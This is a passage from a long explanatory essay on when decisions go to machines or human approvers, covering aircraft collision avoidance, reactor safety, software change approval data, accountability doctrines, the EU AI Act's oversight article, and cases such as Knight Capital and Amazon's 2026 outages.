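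In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550. Neither condition holds exactly, because each flight included many recoveries and the test pilots expected them.

Counts of the jets saved since then vary by date and source. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent save in July 2020. An undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. By April 2022 the Air Force was crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). But Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth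 fighter jet* describes only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed.

Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed. The instructor in Shapiro's story had to watch the cockpit recording to learn whether the system or the student had recovered the jet. Lockheed Martin describes a student who woke up during the recovery and added to the pull himself. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries.

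Even so, the numbers are plausible. DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s crashed into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 times a year, with 24 deaths. Twelve F-16s saved between late 2014 and April 2022 is about 1.6 a year. The comparison is rough because flying hours changed between the two periods and not every F-16 had the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* makes the stronger claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but the laboratory helped develop the system.

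Automatic systems can be hard to add to older aircraft. Taiwan left Auto GCAS out of an upgrade of 139 older F-16s because their analogue flight controls would have needed extensive rewiring and a special computer, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Taiwan's air force asked for faster installation after losing one of the upgraded jets at night. Nobody knows whether the system would have saved the pilot, who had reported a computer fault before he disappeared.

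AFRL has also developed a version that prevents collisions between fighters. When the laboratory described it, the software was ready but the jets lacked a suitable data link to share their positions and speeds. Without that link, the computer lacks the information it needs to act alone, because other aircraft, unlike mapped terrain, can turn at any moment.

### Which actions go to the machine

In each of these systems, the machine takes the action that is urgent and has a known safe direction. Cooling a reactor is nearly always safer than not cooling it, and climbing is nearly always safer for an aircraft heading toward a mountain. In the formula, urgency makes D large, and a known safe direction makes L small because an unnecessary action does little harm.

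| Action | Harm from waiting | Harm if the action is a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start emergency cooling | Severe within minutes | Usually lost electricity | The machine; operators can start it early but can't cancel it |
| Climb or descend to avoid an aircraft | Fatal within about 35 seconds | Usually small if both crews comply | TCAS picks the direction; the pilot flies it |
| Pull a fighter away from the ground | Fatal within seconds | A brief interruption | The machine; the pilot can override it |
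| Release new interest code | Usually small | Possibly large | A colleague |

People keep the decisions that are slower, harder to interpret or impossible to undo. After the first half hour, reactor operators diagnose the fault and bring the plant to a stable long-term shutdown. Air traffic controllers plan safe routes minutes before TCAS would need to act. At the bank, deleting old customer records would be a good action to hold for approval, because the deletion can usually wait a day and may be impossible to reverse.

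How quickly a person must act depends partly on the system's design, so designers who want a human decision can sometimes allow more time for it. A reactor with a larger water tank gives its operators longer to think, and a working visual alert would have given the Zurich controller two more minutes.

For some urgent actions, such as launching an interceptor from the air-defence battery, neither acting nor waiting is safe. D and L are then both large, and the decision depends much more on how well the operator can tell a missile from an airliner in the time available.

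### When nobody knows the numbers

The test is hard to apply because organisations rarely know p, q or L. Suppose the bank can only say that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of its changes are harmful, and that a harmful one costs between £20,000 and £500,000. At the low end, even a perfect reviewer would save only £100 per change, less than the £300 she costs. At the high end, she would need to catch just 1.2 per cent of harmful changes to cover her cost, so the bank can't use the formula to decide whether to keep her review.

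A good record may not narrow the range much. Suppose one release in a thousand would cost the bank £10 million. The bank has about a 61 per cent chance of making 500 releases without one of these failures, and after such a run its managers may conclude that releases are safe. Yet a reviewer who caught half of such failures would save the bank an average of £5,000 per release.

Better data can reverse a decision. Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study gave the number of accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. According to Shapiro, Mapes collected the missing figures and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. Mapes estimated that every dollar spent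 on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft, and the Air Force went ahead with it.

His calculation was easier than the bank's would be, because air forces investigate every crash and log every flying hour, while a software team may never trace a customer's wrong balance to a particular change.

A fixed rule can replace the calculation when good figures aren't available. Reactor designers assume the operator will give no help for the first half hour and build the plant accordingly, instead of estimating how often a startled operator would make the right decision in the first few minutes. This rule can be too cautious, so ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lets the owners of simpler facilities argue for an exception. Because the owners have to justify it, uncertainty about the operator counts against relying on her.

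The bank's managers may not know the reviewer's catch rate, but they can ask whether it is likely to be above 15 per cent, the rate at which the checkpoint breaks even. They could test this by putting known errors into a sample of changes, in a copy of the system that customers don't use, and counting how many she finds.

They should do this for each type of change, because reviewing everything can waste a lot of money even when the average risk justifies it. Suppose 90 out of 100 changes carry almost no risk and the other 10 each have a 20 per cent chance of doing harm. The average risk is still 2 per cent, so reviewing everything costs £30,000 and prevents £100,000 of losses. Reviewing only the ten risky changes prevents the same losses for £3,000, provided the bank can tell in advance which ones they are. On cost alone, the bank should release the other 90 without review, though it may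 still want a named person to answer for each of them.

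## What does a named approver add to accountability?

The bank might want someone to approve even its 90 low-risk changes, because an approval can do more than catch errors. It records who knew what, identifies someone who must explain the decision, and gives a court or an employer someone to punish if the decision was bad. It can also stop one dishonest person from acting alone. A reviewer who catches few mistakes can still serve all these purposes, which helps to explain why organisations keep approval steps that rarely stop anything.

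### Records, reasons, penalties and insiders

When the colleague approves the overdraft code, the pipeline saves her name, the time, the exact version of the code and the test results. Auditors call this record an audit trail. If customers complain in March that the bank overcharged them, the bank can find the change responsible, who wrote it and who approved it.

Armed forces log orders and engagements for similar reasons, and those logs can matter in court. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes her troops commit if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If a log shows that a warning about prisoners being beaten reached her on Monday and that she did nothing until Friday, it is evidence of what she knew.

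A named approver can be asked for the reasons behind a decision, which a log can't provide. After a bad release, the bank can ask the colleague why she thought the code was correct, and a military inquiry can ask an officer why she judged a building to be a legitimate target. Crootof and colleagues point out that algorithms often can't produce satisfying reasons for their results. They add that a person who doesn't understand the algorithm can offer only a rationalisation after the event.

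The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Management must also assess the company's financial controls every year. The Act doesn't mention code review, but software produces the figures, so auditors commonly check that programmers can't release their own changes to financial systems.

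In the armed forces, command responsibility carries a similar threat of punishment, but it applies poorly to machines. It covers crimes committed by people under a commander's control, and a weapon that mistakes an airliner for a missile hasn't committed a crime. If an officer approved the shot, a court can at least judge the officer's decision.

Segregation of duties also protects against insiders. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. He could hide them because he ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons has the same purpose. The second officer in a missile crew is there to prevent one person from launching alone, not to judge whether a war is wise.

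A reviewer can deter theft even with a low catch rate. Suppose a dishonest programmer could steal £100,000 by altering the interest code, and would count getting caught as a loss of £1 million. If the reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing, the programmer can expect to gain £90,000 and lose £100,000, so the theft isn't worth trying. That catch rate is below the 15 per cent she needed to pay for herself by preventing mistakes. Deterrence can fail if the programmer persuades the reviewer to join him, or hides the theft in a change so long that he expects nobody to read it.

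Of the four benefits, only protection against insiders clearly requires the action to wait for approval. The bank could log every release automatically and make one engineer answerable for all changes to the help pages without asking her to approve each one. If something went wrong, she would have to explain why she had let that kind of change go out unreviewed. But she could fairly say she had never seen the change itself, and an approval step removes that excuse.

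### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person in the loop to fill. The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that don't suit the case | A doctor adjusts a risk score that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses them |
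| Resilience | Take over or shut down a failing system | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Spare people from having only a machine decide about them | A judge passes sentence |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | A doctor answers for a diagnosis that software suggested |
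| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | A company adds a reviewer as proof of its caution |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in an automated lorry |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

Most of these roles have little to do with catching errors. A judge who always follows a sentencing program may still satisfy a defendant's wish to hear the sentence from a person, and a lorry driver still earns his wage even if he never has to steer.

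The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs to understand it but not to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge", doesn't need to do either. They want lawmakers to specify the intended role, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding.

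"Humans in the Loop" warns against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, without asking how the two will work together. Michigan's unemployment agency had a system that automatically accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the figures don't show what share of false accusations the reviewers caught, but they show that reviewers missed many.

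### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave philosophers another reason to want a named person in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines can do so, and are therefore responsible for the results.
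3. A learning machine changes with experience, so its maker and operator can't, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore wrong to hold either of them responsible for its behaviour.
5. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, then asks who could answer for a war crime by a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programmer couldn't foresee the choice and may have warned the buyer of the risk. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

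One reply is that people can often predict a machine's error rate. If a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes one account in 500, nobody can say whose account will be next, but the managers know the rate and can answer for accepting it. This reasoning works less well in war, where an enemy may create conditions that no test covered and to which the measured rate no longer applies.

Another reply is to reject the first premise, because people are often responsible for risks they can't control. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded city has chosen to endanger the people there, even if she can't predict whom it will hit. That makes her reckless, which is a lesser wrong than choosing to kill them. If she had tested the weapon carefully and had good reason to trust it, she might deserve no blame. Some people would then call the deaths an accident, while Sparrow would say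 nobody should have used the weapon.

The law can also make a manufacturer pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. This compensates victims, but it doesn't identify anyone who deserves punishment.

The responsibility gap is more plausible as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reads Matthias as arguing that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Requiring an officer to approve every target takes the final choice away from the weapon, but it restores human control only if she can judge the target for herself. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, she has no more control than Sparrow's commander.

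### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She argues that blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over what happened. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

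Crootof and colleagues add that the operator shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system from blame. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about the system, which left pilots with inadequate training material.

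In 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* hit another ship, and ten sailors died. Its captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew at different stations take over the steering without noticing. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. Nobody who developed or deployed the navigation system is known to have faced consequences.

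Navies hold captains responsible for nearly everything aboard because a captain who expects his excuses to be rejected will train the crew harder and check more. But the threat of punishment can't make him guard against a danger that the system's designers have hidden from him.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. She was supervising the car ("on the loop") rather than approving its actions, but Elish's objection applies equally to supervisors.

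According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and didn't correctly predict her path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, so the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

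The investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. The investigators also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the cabin videos that could have shown an operator using a phone.

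Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges over the crash.

*This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper columnist's blog post, describes the safety driver, like the operators at Three Mile Island, as taking the blame for a system she barely controlled. That is only partly right, because she could see the road without the car's alarm and had enough time and authority to brake. Blaming her would have been absurd if she had been watching and the first sign of danger had been an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

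Elish's objection is stronger when applied to how the authorities divided the blame. Uber's managers assigned one person to spend hours watching a car that usually drove itself, with little chance that anyone would notice if she stopped. Crootof and colleagues write that people are known to be bad at sustained vigilance, so her lapse was foreseeable. She was at fault, but she was the only person criminally punished for a failure that several people had helped to cause.

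### What makes blame fair

Crootof and colleagues think that a person in the loop can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. For the colleague at the bank, this means:

- **Time.** She can finish reading the code before anyone expects an answer.
- **Information.** She can see the code itself and the terms it is supposed to follow, as well as the pipeline's summary.
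- **Competence.** She knows enough about interest calculations to recognise an error.
- **Authority to refuse.** She can reject the change without a manager overruling her or marking her down for missing a deadline.

An approver needs expertise, access to the code, enough time and the power to refuse. An expert who has the full code still can't answer for a change if she has only 36 seconds to review it, as the weekly board in the earlier example did. If the bank punishes reviewers for delays, her formal right to refuse may have little practical effect.

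These conditions mean that fair accountability takes time. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes, but the bank allows only one so that it can clear a queue. The bank can still log who approved each change, but when a bad change gets through, much of the blame belongs to the manager who set the limit. In the air-defence battery, the enemy determines how much time the operator has. If she has too little to rule out an airliner, the officers who put her in that position should answer for the result.

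### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into law for "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. It doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

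Article 14 mostly allows a system to act without prior approval if a person can monitor it and intervene, provided that this is enough for the risks involved. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a name. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, which includes some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

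Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each verifier catches 80 per cent of them. One verifier lets 20 through. If the second makes her mistakes independently, only 4 get past both. But if 10 of those 20 matches involve faces so similar that anyone would confuse them, at least 10 get through. The Act requires separate checks, but the two people may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory note) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

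These approvals also leave a record. *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's logging rules, requires the system to be able to record who verified each result. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose suitable people to oversee it. Together, the articles cover most of the conditions for blaming someone fairly.

| Condition | What the Act requires |
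|---|---|
| Time | Articles 14 and 26 don't mention it, though the "necessary support" in Article 26 might include it |
| Information | Article 14: overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | Article 26: overseers have the necessary competence and training |
| Authority to refuse | Article 14: overseers can disregard, override or stop the system; Article 26: they have the necessary authority |

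None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit some requirements for such products where those rules give at least equal protection.

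Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A company could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the system's design didn't change significantly.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseer has attended a course. The inspector would have to plant false matches to find out whether the overseer would reject them, as the bank could do with known errors.

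## Do approval steps make software changes safer?

The main evidence on software approval comes from surveys, counts of failures after approved changes, records of programmers' work and investigations of single accidents, all of which are less direct than a test with planted errors. This evidence gives some support to review by a colleague who knows the code, combined with automated tests, and very little to approval by an outside committee. The size of any benefit is uncertain because nobody in these studies randomly assigned similar changes to approval or no approval.

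### What software teams report

DORA surveys people who work on software about how their organisations approve changes and how well their releases go. In its 2019 results, approval by a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA also found no evidence that formal outside review was linked to a lower change fail rate (the share of changes that go wrong in live use).

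The first result is unsurprising, since waiting for a board almost by definition slows delivery. The second matters more, because preventing failures is the main reason to have a board. However, both are correlations between people's reports about their own workplaces. A programmer who resents the board may exaggerate the delay, and she may not know which changes caused which failures.

A correlation can also hide a real benefit. Suppose 10 per cent of one bank's releases fail, so it sets up a board, and the rate falls to 5 per cent. A second bank has never had a board, and its failure rate has always been 5 per cent. A survey taken now would find no link between boards and failures, although the first bank's board had halved its failure rate. A correlation can also make boards look more useful than they are, because cautious companies may have both boards and better tests.

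DORA's researchers go further and argue that outside approval can cause failures by encouraging larger releases, which their data supported. Managers who respond to each failure by adding another approval may therefore cause more failures. Their explanation is plausible, but the same survey data can't rule out the first bank's story, in which failures came first and the board helped.

DORA still recommends approval, but from a colleague who reviews each change when the programmer submits it. It also recommends automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses. The colleague's approval satisfies segregation of duties, and the development platform records it. Under this advice, the bank would keep the colleague's review but take its board out of routine releases. The board would coordinate teams and settle business questions, such as whether to launch early and accept more risk,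 instead of judging individual changes.

### A million changes at financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data on what happened after changes. It collected figures from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms on more than a million changes they made to live systems in 2019, and added questionnaires and workshops.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
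|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

An incident here means an unplanned interruption to a service or a loss of quality in it, and most were invisible to customers. The overall rate is approximate because the FCA gives the total as just over 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. For a million changes, the rate would be between 1.4 and 2 per cent.

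Major changes usually needed a board's approval and got the most scrutiny, yet they caused incidents more than twice as often as changes in general. Firms sent these changes to a board because they were dangerous, so the higher rate doesn't show that the scrutiny was useless. Replacing the bank's whole interest system would be riskier than correcting one rate, with or without a board. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller ones. The boards prevented more than a third of incidents if 6 per cent of major changes would have caused one without a board, but none if the rate would have been the same 3.8 per cent.

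Emergency changes caused slightly fewer incidents than average, even though firms rush them through with shortened checks. The FCA suggests that staff may not have logged a new incident because one was often already open when the firm made the change. It also suggests that people may take more care in an emergency. Many emergency changes may also be small. All of these explanations could be true even if the usual checks are useful.

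The FCA did find one result in favour of formal control. Firms that had governed change the same way for more than a year had a lower share of incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Perhaps people get better at running a process they know. But firms are also likely to replace their process after a bad year, so new arrangements may be a sign of existing trouble.

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also did better, which fits DORA's argument. But these firms also tended to have less outdated technology, which was itself associated with fewer failures, and with only 23 firms it is very hard to separate the two. Firms that did more of their work in the "DevOps" style, where the people who write software and the people who run it work as one team, had a slightly higher failure rate. This points slightly against DORA's general approach, but the FCA considered the sample too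 small to draw a conclusion.

### What a 90 per cent approval rate can hide

The boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about whether boards work as a check, and suggested that many act more as schedulers, deciding when each change can go ahead.

But we can't tell much from a board's approval rate about its catch rate, the share of harmful changes it refuses. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes, approves 90 and refuses 10. If 3.8 per cent of the approved changes cause an incident, about 3.4 harmful changes got past the board. To calculate the catch rate, we also need to know how many of the 10 refused changes would have caused an incident, and the FCA doesn't report that.

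If the board refused changes at random, 3.8 per cent of the 10 it refused, or about 0.4 of a change, would also have been harmful. It missed another 3.4, so it caught 0.4 of 3.8 harmful changes, or about 10 per cent. If every refusal was correct, it caught 10 of 13.4, or about 75 per cent.

The same calculation for other approval rates gives:

| Changes approved | Catch rate if refusals are random | Catch rate if every refusal is correct |
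|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 75% |
| 95% | 5% | about 58% |
| 99% | 1% | about 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A board could even do worse than chance, if it refused sound changes because they looked unfamiliar and let the harmful ones through.

In the earlier example, the bank's reviewer had to catch 15 per cent of harmful changes to cover her cost. A board that approves 90 per cent of changes could catch more or less than that share. If it refuses changes at random, it blocks about 25 sound changes for every harmful one, so it would be expensive as well as ineffective.

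A board that never refuses a change could still prevent failures. Its questions might lead a programmer to find an error, and if the board then approves the corrected version, the records will contain only an approval. Programmers who expect hard questions may also test more carefully before they submit anything. But such a board could equally delay changes without preventing any failures. A firm could find out whether its board helps by recording how often the board's questions lead to a correction, and by running any refused changes in a test copy of its system.

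### What happens when colleagues review more code

Researchers have studied DORA's preferred alternative, review by a colleague, for longer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises what they had learned before AI tools began to write much of the code. Reviewers looked for defects, but they also passed on knowledge, trained new colleagues and kept the team aware of what was changing. Studies of project records linked participation in review to better software later. But review was mentally demanding, and the size and spread of a change affected how well reviewers found its defects.

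AI tools have since increased the amount of code that reviewers face. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

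| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Review load per reviewer (earlier level = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. As expected from the queueing formula, reviewers couldn't keep up by working as before. By rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that got a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, while the number that got none quadrupled.

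Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer between first human review and merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size. But the company kept up with the extra work mainly by letting some pull requests skip human review. Late in the study, it began using AI review and automatic approval for them.

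After human review coverage fell from 89 to 68 per cent, He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers were also not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. One might have expected more failures if human review had been preventing many of them, but the researchers claim only that the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

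The steady revert rate has several possible explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many harmful changes. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford took roughly this view in their 2015 paper *Code reviews do not find bugs*. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The company may have kept human review for the riskier changes and so lost little by skipping it for the others. Or skipping review may have done harm that the revert rate doesn't capture, because the rate excludes defects nobody has found and failures engineers fixed without reverting the change.

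The merge rate doesn't answer the question either. It fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reviewers may have become stricter, or programmers may have abandoned more AI-written attempts. Other companies may not get the same results, because this one gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

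Public software projects, by contrast, seem to have increased human review of AI-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for pull requests written by people. The projects also merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, whereas AI-written changes at the company were slower than others.

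Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if she counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. This matters for segregation of duties because the bank's programmer could have an agent write the overdraft code and approve it himself, and the log would show an author and a separate approver. But he would have explained the interest rule to the agent, so he would share any misunderstanding behind its code.

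### The second check that Knight Capital didn't make

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in a legal order. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the failure developed like this:

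1. Until 2003, Knight used a function called Power Peg, which filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market. A counter told it to stop when the customer had all the shares.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program. It left Power Peg on its servers and didn't test whether the function still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the software switch that had once turned it on.
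4. A technician installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers.
5. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company ended up with billions of dollars in stock positions it had never meant to take.

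Nobody had checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the disaster. If a check cost $500 per release and had a 50 per cent chance of catching a mistake this costly, it would pay for itself even if the mistake happened only once in 460,000 releases.

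This is the best case for a second check in software, but it supports checking the installation itself rather than approving the plan beforehand. A change advisory board that met before the installation would have seen a sensible plan. The mistake came later, when somebody copied files to seven servers instead of eight. A colleague with a list of the servers, or a short program that compared them, could have found it in minutes.

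Knight also missed chances to act after the installation. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it and Knight had never connected it to anything that could stop orders. A limit that stopped orders automatically would have cut the loss without anyone having to find the cause.

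Then the staff tried to repair the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on Power Peg there too. A second opinion might have stopped them, but Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the failure, so a five-minute review of a correct repair would have cost about $50 million.

They could have avoided this choice by disconnecting the router from the market first and looking for the fault afterwards. The SEC said Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do that. Disconnecting the router, like starting a reactor's emergency cooling, was urgent and known to be the safe action, so it shouldn't have had to wait for a diagnosis.

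Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying most of the findings, according to NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a record of the case. One disaster can't show how often second checks prevent losses, and investigators don't write reports about releases where a second technician found nothing wrong.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. During one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained internal documents about a meeting on the failures, and the newspaper and Amazon have since disagreed about what the company decided.

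According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) included both the report and Amazon's reply to Fortune that no such requirement exists. Amazon also published a statement denying that it had new approval rules for engineers using AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

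The documents don't entirely fit Amazon's account of the causes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an early version of the meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. But whoever deleted it may have done so because the claim was wrong.

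Amazon does seem to have slowed some changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme meant to add "controlled friction" to changes in roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra steps depended on the system's importance and not on whether an engineer had used AI.

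Later reporting hasn't settled whether the sign-off rule existed. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI* (November 2026), Bishop reported that the company had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The revision concerns what Amazon expects of its engineers, not who has to approve their code.

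Requiring senior sign-off might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects with AI. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake, but one who checked the advice against the same page would probably have approved the change. Amazon also says its systems let the error do more damage than it should have. Limiting the damage an error can do could fix that, whether or not anyone spotted the error.

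## How much time does weapons control leave for a human decision?

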